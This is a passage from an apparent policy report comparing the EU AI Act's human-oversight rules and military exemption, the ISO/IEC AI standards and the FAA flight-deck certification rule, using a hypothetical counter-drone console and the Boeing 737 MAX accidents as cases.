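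A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk. A function counts as a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and mere "user assistance" does not qualify. This distinction would be risky to copy for military use, because a manufacturer could call the console's threat ranking user assistance even though the operator will usually shoot at the top-ranked target.

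The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. One of them, EN 18229-1, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC plan it as a common standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. For weapon designers, EN 18229-1 could matter more than Article 14 itself, because it is the natural place for test methods and criteria. Until it is final, nobody can tell whether it will include a way to measure effective oversight or mostly list documents to prepare.

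Article 14 has no track record as a template. No authority has yet enforced it against a provider, and there are no before-and-after accident figures. Section 25.1302, which covers flight decks, has by contrast been in use for years.

### What "exclusively" means

The European Commission's original proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) quotes it. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law in The Hague, was already asking for a clearer boundary. The final Article 2(3) is broader. It excludes any system that somebody supplies, deploys or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether or not they have modified it. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as public bodies.

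The exemption therefore depends on what the AI is used for, not on who uses it. It can cover a private contractor, but it does not cover a defence ministry using AI for a civilian purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm this reading, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation.

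Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains the exemption for military and defence uses. It cites the member states' responsibility for national security under the EU treaty and the particular nature of national and common defence policy. Because that policy is subject to public international law, the recital calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

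International law governs attacks, but it has no provisions on what an operator's screen must show or what a stop button must do. Traffic laws, similarly, don't remove the need for rules on how brakes are made. The recital gives a good reason for leaving the legality of attacks to international law, but not for leaving the operator's console without product rules.

### Three test cases

**A targeting system for an army.** If a company builds the console for an army and the army uses it to defend a base, the Act applies to neither of them. If the army lent the console to the police to protect a football stadium, it would come within the Act because its purpose would then be public security. Even without the military exemption, though, Article 14 might not cover a weapon interface like this one, because the article applies only to high-risk systems and shooting down drones does not obviously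 fit any of the uses in Annex III.

Suppose a company sells software that finds missing hikers in aerial video, and an army adapts it to find tanks from a drone. Recital 24 excludes a civilian system from the Act when someone uses it for military purposes, whether or not they modify it. The Act still covers the version for mountain rescuers. If the company offers one product for both purposes from the start, it must make that dual-use system comply with the Act, though the army's own use remains exempt.

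Suppliers that sell to both civilian and military buyers could bring some civilian oversight features into weapons by accident. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects these suppliers to need at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. But she doubts that building separate systems to avoid the Act would pay. If it would not, some armies will receive the compliant version because it is the only one for sale. They could still remove its safeguards. A drone display that is good enough for finding hikers may also be unsuitable for targeting tanks, because a false alarm in a search wastes a rescue flight, while one in an attack may kill someone.

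The Act applies to a military surveillance tool lent to border police, even temporarily, because the police are using it for law enforcement or public security. The European Commission says the Act also covers Frontex, the EU's border agency. The tool would probably be high-risk, since Annex III covers certain systems for detecting or identifying people in border control.

The user must then ensure that the tool complies before using it. A border force or the police may find this difficult, because Article 14 is mostly about design and they cannot redesign a borrowed tool. They may also be unable to see its test results if the army has classified them. The transition periods leave another gap. The high-risk rules don't start until December 2027, and a tool already in service might have until August 2030, though it is unclear whether earlier military service would count. The Act's prohibitions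 have applied since February 2025, so they would bind the police from the first day of use.

EU case law makes it harder for a government to avoid all this by calling its border patrols national security. As Vogiatzoglou explains, the Court of Justice treats a threat to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disturbances and crime. Routine patrols seem to fall under public security. A government that believes a hostile state is organising the crossings would have a better argument for national security, and the boundary is unclear enough that countries could decide similar cases differently.

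### Is the exemption justified?

The best argument for the exemption is the division of powers that Kowalczewska stresses. Member states never gave the EU general power over their armed forces, so even an excellent EU rule for weapon interfaces might lack a legal basis. A national parliament, however, could already apply the five abilities to its own armed forces.

Secrecy is a weaker argument for the military exemption. The Act requires some deployers to register systems in an EU database and to report risks to market authorities, and an army can't disclose its classifier's weaknesses that way. But Article 26 already exempts the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities from its reporting duty while leaving the other duties in place. A similar rule could work for weapons, with security-cleared inspectors and reports that stay inside the ministry.

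Defenders of the exemption also point out that exempt systems are still regulated. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), by the law firm CMS, lists international humanitarian law, export controls, data protection and procurement law, which shapes testing obligations and control over updates. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify makes the same point in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), calling the procurement, certification and operational standards "de facto mandatory". He is probably right that no serious army buys a weapon without testing it, but the tests may not cover the operator's ability to catch a wrong label.

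Most of the critics Besliu interviewed worry about military AI moving into civilian use. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that systems trained on military data may not meet EU standards when they are repurposed. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thinks checking them at that point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or trained the model, a difficulty the border police would face.

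Vogiatzoglou objects on legal grounds, arguing that Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with EU primary law, which would override the Act. In its 2020 judgment *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, but Article 2(3) also covers private companies. A future judgment could narrow the exemption for, say, a surveillance company working for an intelligence service. Such a judgment seems much less likely to bring the console under Article 14, because the treaties have separate provisions on defence.

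These criticisms are strongest for surveillance and dual-use products and have little bearing on the operator of a weapon used only by the army. Ajanovic comes closest to addressing that case when he calls for safeguards and oversight in military systems themselves, but he is asking for new rules, which a narrower reading of "exclusively" would not provide.

### A condition on defence money

The EU does use its budget to impose one condition on human control of weapons. According to CMS, the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, will not support autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people. In April 2026, the European Commission announced €1.07 billion from the fund for 57 projects.

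The condition is firmer than a political declaration, because a project that fails it gets no money. It is also narrow, and would probably not cover the console's Veto mode, because the console attacks drones, even though the wreckage could kill someone in the town. "Meaningful" raises the same problem as "appropriate", and the five abilities in Article 14 would be a reasonable first draft of a definition. An applicant could show the fund's evaluators how an operator would notice a malfunction, interpret a label, refuse a strike and stop the weapon.

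The condition also does little to constrain a weapon once development ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". No single EU institution has the authority to track the resulting AI systems once they are developed. An army could buy a weapon that met the condition during development and later change its software to give the operator less time to refuse.

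## What do the ISO/IEC standards on AI require?

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their AI standards in a joint committee. Four of the committee's documents matter for the console:

- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with AI.
- ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess an AI system's effects on people.
- ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes what an AI system needs so that somebody outside it can observe it and take control.
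- ISO/IEC 42105, a draft, gives guidance on human oversight.

All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and none has a military exemption. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation, including a public authority, that provides or uses AI, "regardless of size, type and nature". Armies and arms makers can therefore adopt it as it stands. The European Defence Agency already lists 42001 and TS 8200 among standards for trustworthy AI in defence. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, and 34 countries had until September to make it a national standard, though companies in those countries can still choose not to follow it.

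### The management cycle

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the console's maker would first decide which of its activities the management system covers. Its top managers would issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The maker would then define which risks it accepts, assess how its AI could affect the company, individuals and society, and choose measures against the unacceptable risks. Later it would monitor the results, audit itself, have its managers review the findings and correct any problems.

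ISO/IEC 42001 calls these measures "controls", which can be confused with physical controls such as buttons and levers. A control in the standard's sense can be a policy, a device or a training course, and it still counts as a control if it doesn't have the intended effect.

Annex A of the standard is a reference list of controls. The maker has to compare the controls it has chosen with this list and write a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. The maker may leave out a control that it judged unnecessary in its own risk assessment.

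Several of these controls involve human oversight, including one on defining and allocating roles. A comparison by NIST, the US standards institute, lists human resources among the resources the standard covers, alongside data, tools and computing power. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, reads control A.9.2, on processes for responsible use, as a duty to map where people approve or halt the AI's output and to name individuals with documented power to override it. That duty would suit the console well, but it is the interpretation of a vendor with an interest in strict requirements.

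Under these standards, the maker sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, and its designated managers accept whatever risk remains. This is reasonable for office software, where the company suffers much of the harm from its own mistakes. But when a weapon is fired from a military console, the people living where the wreckage falls have had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

### What an auditor would look at

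An auditor who visited the console's maker would mostly read documents and interview staff. The auditor would probably ask for:

- the name of the person responsible for the operator's display, and the limits of that person's authority
- training records
- the risk assessment and the statement of applicability
- the impact assessment, including foreseeable misuse such as leaving Veto mode on overnight
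- records of operators refusing or overriding recommendations
- the findings of internal audits and what the maker did about them

The training records matter because the organisation must keep its people competent and hold evidence of their competence, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. Sprinto, another compliance vendor, says the strongest evidence of oversight is records of people intervening in an AI system. A new weapon may have no such records because nobody has used it in an attack yet.

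ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on text size, the number of tracks per operator or the seconds available to refuse a shot, so an auditor would not test at the console whether an operator can read the screen in time. For example, the auditor might confirm that twelve operators had passed a training course without learning that the course used four slow drones, when the base expects forty fast ones.

The maker could still include the screen in the audit. The standard requires organisations to plan how to evaluate whether their measures work. If the maker set an objective that trained operators catch nine out of ten wrong labels within five seconds, the auditor could ask for the trial results. An army could write such an objective into the contract. The certificate would then be much more useful to the army, but only because the army had set the pass mark itself.

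ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on the impact assessment. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, an assessment covers intended and unintended uses, the place of deployment, the people affected, and the size and likelihood of each benefit and harm. The organisation decides who signs it off and when it needs outside validation, and repeats it after significant changes. Moving the console from farmland to a city or retraining the classifier on different data would require a new assessment.

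CMS also expects a good assessment to involve consulting the people affected. An army could ask people living near a permanent base about falling wreckage, but a unit that moves every night could not consult the people around it.

### Observing a machine and taking it over

TS 8200 deals much more directly with the AI system itself. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) gives two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state well enough for a controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The document calls controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight", so a console could be controllable and still be poorly overseen.

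A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a subsystem that receives signals. The recall button on the console is one control point, and the radio receiver in the interceptor is another. The recall fails if either of them fails.

The controller can be an authorised human "or another external agent". A supervising program that blocked doubtful shots would count as a controller, so the console could meet both conditions without a human operator. A military version would have to specify which control points need a human controller.

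ISO/IEC TS 8200 also defines a safe state, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and an uncertain state counts as unsafe. During an attack, the console may have no safe state by this definition, since firing and holding fire can both get someone killed. A weapon designer would therefore need to rank the unsafe states by how much harm each is likely to cause.

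Another definition fits weapons well. A system is in an *out-of-control state* when it is unsafe and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because of a communication failure. An interceptor drone with a jammed link is in this state. Designers can use the definition to decide when the console should switch off the recall button.

The document is less helpful on what the operator should see. It recommends that "qualified stakeholders" be able to observe the system's states through means such as logs and debugging tools, which suit an engineer better than an operator under attack. For the interface itself, it refers readers to ISO/IEC 25059, which treats user controllability as part of usability.

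### One handover on the console

In a transfer of control, one side releases a set of control points and the other takes them over. TS 8200 calls the second step "engagement", but weapon designers should reserve that word for firing.

Suppose the console is in Veto mode, with three hostile tracks in the zone and one interceptor drone in the air. Fog rolls in, and the operator no longer trusts the labels and wants to approve each shot.

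1. The console shows its mode, the shots it is about to fire, and whether the interceptor can still receive orders.
2. The operator selects Approve mode. The request covers the permission to fire at every track in the zone, which is its "span of control".
3. The console gives up its permission to fire by itself.
4. The operator takes over that permission, and the screen confirms that three tracks now await a decision.

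The third and fourth steps have to happen together. If the console gives up control and the operator never gets the confirmation, the drones keep approaching while the operator believes the console is still shooting at them. If the operator takes over before the console gives up control, the console may fire at a track the operator is still examining. The change of mode should be an "atomic operation", a computing term included in TS 8200 for an operation that either happens completely or not at all.

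The transfer doesn't stop anything by itself. The interceptor already in the air flies on until the operator recalls it, so the confirmation should show that interceptor as well as the three waiting tracks.

The change of mode can also fail. In that case, TS 8200 suggests that a system can return to its original state, then try again or stay there. For the console, that state would be Veto mode, which the operator was trying to leave. The designers would have to choose whether the console keeps firing or holds its fire, and the commander should know their choice before an attack.

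TS 8200 states that a transfer of control should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity. Designers have to express the time limit in seconds. They should also expect uncertainty on both sides, since the operator may need a moment to understand three tracks that the software has followed for minutes.

The document then covers verification and validation, including functional and non-functional tests and sample forms for the results. To verify the handover, engineers could check that the console never fires by itself after the third step, even while somebody jams its radio. To validate it, they could put trained operators through a simulated attack and ask them, at random moments, who controls each shot. Retrospective validation could use recordings from real attacks. These tests would not cover every case, because systems built with deep learning can always have states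 that their developers did not identify.

### The draft on human oversight

ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 and concentrates on people. The draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), gives all types of organisations guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle. The project began in August 2023, and the national standards bodies started a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 24 November 2025. The German public could comment until 16 February 2026. Germany's standards body still listed it as a draft in mid-2026, and no final version seems to have come out since. In July 2026, Britain's standards body released a European draft on the same subject as BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

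Since ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, a maker probably won't be able to get a certificate for following it. An army could still turn parts of the final text into contract requirements.

### What the certificates cover

A company that wants a 42001 certificate hires a certifier to audit it, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. UKAS, the British accreditation body, gave its first accreditation for 42001 to BSI. Accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but neither the certifier nor the accreditation body tests the company's products. Anaplan, a software company with a 42001 certificate, acknowledges that certification applies to the organisation and not to a product or model.

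Organisations choose the scope of their certification, so a certificate can cover very little. LRQA's *ISO 42001 2023 Certificate* (2026) covers the British IT firm ANS as a user of third-party tools such as Copilot. An arms maker could get a similar certificate for its AI office assistants and leave its weapons out.

Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector, received its certificate in April 2026. According to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), the scope includes advisory services, proprietary and commercial AI technologies, and computing infrastructure in the UK. The announcement does not mention weapons or operator interfaces. BSI's case study *Accelleo builds trusted defence AI with ISO/IEC 42001* describes an audit that focused on interpretation, learning and improvement "rather than compliance alone". That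 focus may well have helped Accelleo, but a ministry relying on the certificate would probably want more information about compliance.

The Spanish technology group GMV also works in defence. AENOR's *Artificial Intelligence Management System Certification* (2026) covers one GMV company's development and deployment of its own and other firms' AI systems. The certificate doesn't state whether this includes defence work. A buyer would need the statement of applicability cited in the certificate to see which controls the company left out.

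No defence ministry or large arms maker appears to have announced a 42001 certificate, but some security services have one. The UAE's interior ministry obtained its certificate in May 2026 as a developer, provider and user of AI, according to Emirates 24/7's *UAE Ministry of Interior becomes first federal entity to achieve ISO AI* (2026), and Bureau Veritas has certified Dubai Police.

Defence ministries already submit to civilian audits of other kinds. *The Ministry of Defence has certified its Information Security Management System* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) reports a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. *ISO Corporate Compliance* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024), a tender, sought auditors to certify the UK's defence procurement agency for information security and quality management. DroneShield's information security certificate covers the design, development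 and support of its counter-drone equipment. Such a certificate shows that a company protects its designs, but not whether its displays are any good.

### Can a certified company build a bad interface?

The certificate would be valid even if the console's screen showed only "hostile, 94%". It might even leave the army worse off if it reassured the army enough to skip its own trial.

Interfaces are often bad because nobody was responsible for some part of them. For example, the classifier team may assume that the display team will explain the confidence figure, the display team may leave that to the training course, and the trainers may never learn what the figure means. Each team's part could still pass its own test. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top managers to assign responsibilities and authorities, so an auditor could find this gap by asking who is responsible for the figure, perhaps years before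 an operator sees the screen.

This is a good reason to use the standard alongside trials, though nobody seems to have compared the interfaces of certified and uncertified makers. The standard also works only if the responsible person has real authority. A display manager who can't delay a delivery is mainly someone to blame afterwards. The current pressure to field counter-drone weapons quickly makes delays harder to defend. An auditor could learn a lot about the manager's authority by asking when they last delayed a release.

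## What must a flight deck show before it is certified?

Approval of a new airliner flight deck depends on how people perform with the equipment, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under section 25.1302 and its European equivalent, CS 25.1302, the manufacturer must show that trained pilots can do their tasks safely with each item, both alone and in combination with the rest of the flight deck. Two displays that each work well alone could still fail in combination if they used the same symbol to mean different things.

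### The four clauses

Clause (a) requires controls for every task and the information the crew needs to perform it. These tasks include operating the equipment itself, such as typing a route into the flight computer, and tasks the equipment helps with, such as using a mark on the speed display to stay above the minimum speed. The aircraft maker Cessna feared that manufacturers would have to describe every function of every device in the flight manual. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied in its 2013 final rule that a major function of section 25.1302 is to make the installed systems, rather than the manual, provide what the crew needs to know.

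Clause (b) requires controls and information to be clear and as precise as the task requires. Extra precision can make a display harder to read, for example by adding digits. Access has to match the urgency, frequency and duration of the task, so an urgent control should take few steps to reach, while a rarely used one can sit deeper in a menu. Pilots must also be able to see the effects of their actions wherever safety depends on it. A switch's position may not show this, since the switch can point to "open" while the valve stays shut.

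Under clause (c), equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. AC 25.1302-1, the FAA's guidance on the rule, explains that pilots should be able to know what a system is doing and why, but don't need to know its computer code. To intervene, they have to notice that something needs changing, choose an action, carry it out and see how the aircraft responds, so a stop button covers only part of the sequence.

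Clause (d) covers the mistakes that good pilots will still make with good equipment. The equipment must help them manage errors that designers can reasonably expect, "to the extent practicable". This qualifier allows exceptions for safeguards that would cost too much or get in the crew's way. The FAA also counts some deliberate acts as errors. If a crew ignores a genuine alert because it looks like another false alarm, the design may be at fault for producing so many false alarms.

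The American and European texts differ mainly in this last clause. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, assumes that the crew is "acting in good faith". The American version instead explicitly excludes malicious acts, reckless acts and errors that result from violence. Both exclude lapses in manual flying skill. The FAA says the two versions have the same effect.

### Why the regulators wrote it

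According to accident analyses, crew performance and error were significant factors in most airliner accidents. Regulators already had rules for parts of the problem, such as where to put controls and which way they move, but those rules didn't cover newer devices like on-screen cursors. Regulators had also accepted some designs they knew contributed to errors, because they expected training or procedures to compensate. The FAA now believes that approach is often inappropriate.

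An advisory group charged with harmonising US and European rules recommended the new requirements in June 2004. Europe adopted them in 2006 and the United States in May 2013. The FAA calculated that its version would add no costs or safety benefits, because manufacturers already met the European rule or intended to. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule.

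Cessna warned that officials would disagree about such "highly subjective criteria". The FAA answered that having no criteria causes more disagreement, and that guidance would help. Cessna was partly right, because the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities applied nearly identical texts differently. For example, some gave credit for evaluations during development, while others wanted to wait for the final product. A joint group of the four authorities took up the problem in CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018). The authorities signed common guidance in 2022, nine years after the American rule.

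### Three questions for a display

Pilots supervise an autopilot much as the operator supervises the console in Veto mode. For automated systems of this kind, AC 25.1302-1 says that displays should let the crew answer three questions:

- What is it doing?
- What is it trying to do?
- What is it going to do next?

A display that shows only "autopilot on" gives the crew little information about what the autopilot is doing. The crew also needs to know that it is descending, that its target altitude is 10,000 feet, and that it will level off there. Directive 3000.09's clause on system status clearly covers the system's present state, but not necessarily its goals or next action.

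Displays should also show any change of state and the crew's own entries, so that pilots can catch a wrong number. The current mode should always be visible. If the autopilot changes mode without a command from the pilots, the display has to make that obvious. The system must also warn them when it is close to its operating limits or can't do what they have selected.

The pilots' union ALPA wanted the FAA to go further and keep crews actively involved in controlling every system, because people who only monitor find it harder to notice failures. The FAA refused, saying this could add a lot of work. It did agree that a design should help the crew understand the situation, detect failures and decide in time whether to intervene. The union's concern is serious because a display can show the information needed for all three tasks while nobody is looking at it.

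### Four ways to manage an error

A design can deal with a crew error in one or more of these ways:

- **Detection and recovery:** the crew can notice the error and reverse it, for instance with an undo function.
- **Visible, survivable effects:** the crew can see what the error has done to the aircraft and still fly and land safely.
- **Discouragement:** a switch guard, an interlock or a request for confirmation makes the error less likely.
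- **Prevention by the system:** the software rejects an impossible radio frequency, or removes a symbol from the display when the data behind it are invalid.

The right safeguard depends partly on whether the crew can undo the action. On many airliners, pilots can disconnect the drive of an electrical generator but can't reconnect it in flight, so the switch has a guard. An alert often isn't enough by itself. If a pilot accidentally shuts down a hydraulic pump, the crew may mistake the low-pressure message for a sign of a mechanical fault and never realise that one of them caused the problem.

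The FAA also warns that too many safeguards could stop pilots from using their judgement in a situation the designers didn't foresee. Crews may find ways around safeguards that annoy them every day. An engine shutdown control, for example, shouldn't have so many guards that pilots can't use it quickly and reliably in an emergency. This warning is also useful for anyone who wants to add another confirmation prompt to a weapon's refuse button.

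### One autopilot mode change

A hypothetical autopilot has a single knob for setting the descent, in feet per minute in rate mode or in degrees in angle mode. The window above the knob shows "30" for both 3,000 feet per minute and 3.0 degrees. The crew wants to change from rate mode to angle mode for the approach to an airport.

At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a three-degree descent loses about 740 feet per minute. If the pilot sets "30" for that angle but the autopilot is still in rate mode, it will command a descent about four times as fast as the pilot intended.

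The manufacturer starts by declaring the **intended function**. The FAA considers a phrase like "enhances situation awareness" too vague; "holds a rate or an angle of descent that the pilot has set" is better. The manufacturer must then state which decisions the crew will base on the display, what other information pilots will use with it, and what it has assumed about flight conditions.

It derives the **tasks** from this. The pilots have to check the current mode, select angle mode, set three degrees, confirm that the aircraft is following the new path, and take over if it isn't. These tasks already reveal a problem with the window, because it doesn't show which mode is active and a correct-looking number hides the error.

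Next, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on how closely to examine the knob. Scrutiny generally rises with three things:

- **novelty**, such as a new technology or a new way of interacting with an old one
- **complexity** for the crew, for which the FAA's own examples include a knob with several modes
- **integration**, meaning how far the equipment depends on or affects other systems

A knob would need less scrutiny if pilots had used the same one for years on a similar aircraft, and more if the manufacturer had moved its function to a touch screen and linked it to a new flight computer.

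The manufacturer then matches the design to the rules. Clause (b) requires a clear display and feedback on the mode change, clause (c) predictable behaviour, and clause (d) a way to catch the wrong mode. Section 25.1329, a separate rule for autopilots, also applies. The obvious improvement is to show "3,000 ft/min" or "3.0°" with the name of the mode in the pilots' main view, and perhaps a preview of the path before they confirm it.

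Finally, the manufacturer has to choose a **means of compliance**. An entry in its plan, loosely following CATA's sample table, might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the knob |
|---|---|
| Function | Hold a rate or an angle of descent |
| Crew task | Change from rate to angle and set three degrees |
| Possible error | The pilot sets "30" while the autopilot is still in rate mode |
| Purpose of the evaluation | Find out whether crews notice the wrong mode and recover in time |
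| Requirements | 25.1302(b), (c) and (d) |
| Means of compliance | Simulator evaluation with several crews |

### What counts as evidence

AC 25.1302-1 lists five general means of compliance. A manufacturer can:

- state that the design is similar to one the authority has already approved
- describe it with drawings and explanations
- calculate or analyse
- run evaluations in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft
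- run formal tests

An evaluation can use an unfinished product and usually takes place without the certifying official, whereas a test needs equipment that conforms to the final design, and the official attends.

Analysis can show that pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach the knob, but not that they will notice the wrong mode. If the two modes were a new way of managing the display, the FAA wouldn't accept analysis alone and would expect the manufacturer to test typical flights in a simulator or in the air. A statement of similarity also has limits, because two features that worked on separate aircraft may clash on the same flight deck.

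The common guidance from CATA calls for a minimum of three to five different crews in the simulator sessions, depending on the assessment, including the authority's own crew if it takes part. The crews should resemble future users in training and experience, and nobody should tell them beforehand which failures to expect. They then face an event likely to provoke a mistake. For the descent knob, air traffic control might change the approach just as the pilot reaches for the mode button.

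A trained observer records hesitation, odd strategies and remarks as well as errors, and interviews the crew afterwards. Questionnaires aren't enough, because pilots don't notice all of their own mistakes. The authorities also generally reject a plan with a single test at the end, when a redesign would be expensive. Several rounds of testing during development let the manufacturer fix the window and test it again.

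A test with five crews often won't reveal a rare error. If one crew in twenty would set the knob in the wrong mode, there is a 77% chance that none of the five will make that error. The FAA states in its circular that nobody has a validated way to predict how likely crew errors are, and that it isn't feasible to set a permitted error rate for these evaluations. A session without errors may only mean that the scenario was too easy.

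The flight-deck rule also has no general pass mark for human error, so two experts could still disagree about whether the knob is good enough. But the rule requires the manufacturer to write down in advance the task, the likely mistake and the purpose of each trial, and then to defend the results to an outside authority. Neither Directive 3000.09's interface clauses nor an ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires that much.

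### Alerts and workload

A separate rule, section 25.1322, covers alerts. The version that took effect in 1977 prescribed coloured lights, which the FAA later considered outdated because newer alerts can combine sound, text and touch. According to the FAA (2022), the current rule ranks alerts by how quickly the crew has to respond:

- **Warning:** the crew must notice and act immediately.
- **Caution:** the crew must notice immediately and act afterwards.
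- **Advisory:** the crew must notice and may have to act later.

Warnings and cautions have to reach at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. They must also remain intelligible when several go off at once. Manufacturers have to limit red, amber and yellow elsewhere on the flight deck, because pilots stop noticing those colours if they see them too often. Operators of a military console would likewise stop noticing red if it showed forty tracks in that colour.

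Section 25.1523 sets the minimum crew, and a manufacturer must show that this crew can handle the workload. Manufacturers sometimes used workload ratings as their main evidence for section 25.1302 too, but the four authorities now agree that this isn't sufficient. A pilot in the wrong descent mode may feel relaxed and report a low workload until the aircraft is close to the ground.

### Limits that matter for weapons

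The rule applies to "qualified flightcrew members trained in their use", so designers don't have to compensate for poor training or lack of experience. This works in civil aviation because other rules govern licences, training and checks. But Cessna pointed out that manufacturers nearly always seek approval for an aircraft before its training programme exists, so they have to guess what the training will cover. An army that loses experienced operators and replaces them after a short course would break the assumption that users are qualified and trained, even if the console hadn't changed.

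The error clause is harder to transfer. In the eCFR text, it doesn't apply to errors "resulting from acts or threats of violence", including actions under duress. The FAA thinks airliner designers can't reasonably be expected to anticipate and prevent such actions, which makes sense for a hijacking. But the counter-drone console exists because people attack the base. If an operator blocks the wrong track while a drone is diving at the building, the maker could argue that clause (d) doesn't cover the error because it resulted from violence. A military version would have to remove the exclusion or restrict it to physical coercion of the operator.

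The circular AC 25.1302-1 adds another limit that isn't in the rule's text. It excludes "automatic systems" that need little or no human interaction from clause (c), which covers predictable behaviour and intervention. Its examples are engine-control computers and yaw dampers, which steady an aircraft's side-to-side motion. Other rules cover these systems.

Applied to weapons, this clause would misplace the duty to behave predictably. Approve mode would have that duty because the operator works with it constantly, but a weapon that searches for targets by itself after launch could be exempt because it needs no operator. Veto mode would probably be covered, since the operator is supposed to supervise it, but a maker could argue that it runs by itself once the commander has switched it on.

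### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the main failure of this approach to certification. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* examines how Boeing and the FAA had assessed the system involved in both accidents.

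The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. If the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps in, and a sensor indicated that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

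Boeing assumed that if MCAS operated when it shouldn't, pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal flight controls, promptly relieve the extra force on those controls, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. That procedure included switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

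FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models. Boeing also tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated the tail's movement without a faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't get the other alerts that a bad sensor would set off.

### What the crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the sensor on the captain's side read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The captain's control column began to shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in about six minutes near the end of the flight. The crew repeatedly countered it, but not fully in the last few cases.

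A different crew had faced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The captain switched off the tail motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew worked through three checklists. Their flight shows that recovery was possible, but not that Boeing's assumption was sound, since even this crew didn't go straight to the expected procedure.

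The Ethiopian crew knew about the motor switches, discussed them and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

Pilots were physically able to perform each expected reaction, and Boeing had tested something that looked like the failure, but without everything else that was happening on the flight deck. A vibrating control column and conflicting speed readings could suggest several problems, and no display showed the pilots which action mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' response. It compared the accidents with the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009, when a series of failure messages also didn't help the crew work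 out what was wrong.

The accidents are an imperfect test of section 25.1302. Boeing's assumptions were part of the system safety assessment, which falls mainly under another rule, section 25.1309. The MAX was a derivative of an older model, and a modified aircraft doesn't always have to meet every newer rule. MCAS also resembled the automatic systems that the FAA's circular excludes from clause (c), because it acted without the pilots selecting it. Still, the accidents are evidence against any method that relies on a manufacturer's prediction of what trained people will do, and section 25.1302 relies heavily on such predictions.

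### What investigators recommended

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted Boeing, and then other manufacturers, to recheck every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to uncommanded flight-control movements. They would have to consider all the alerts that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators.

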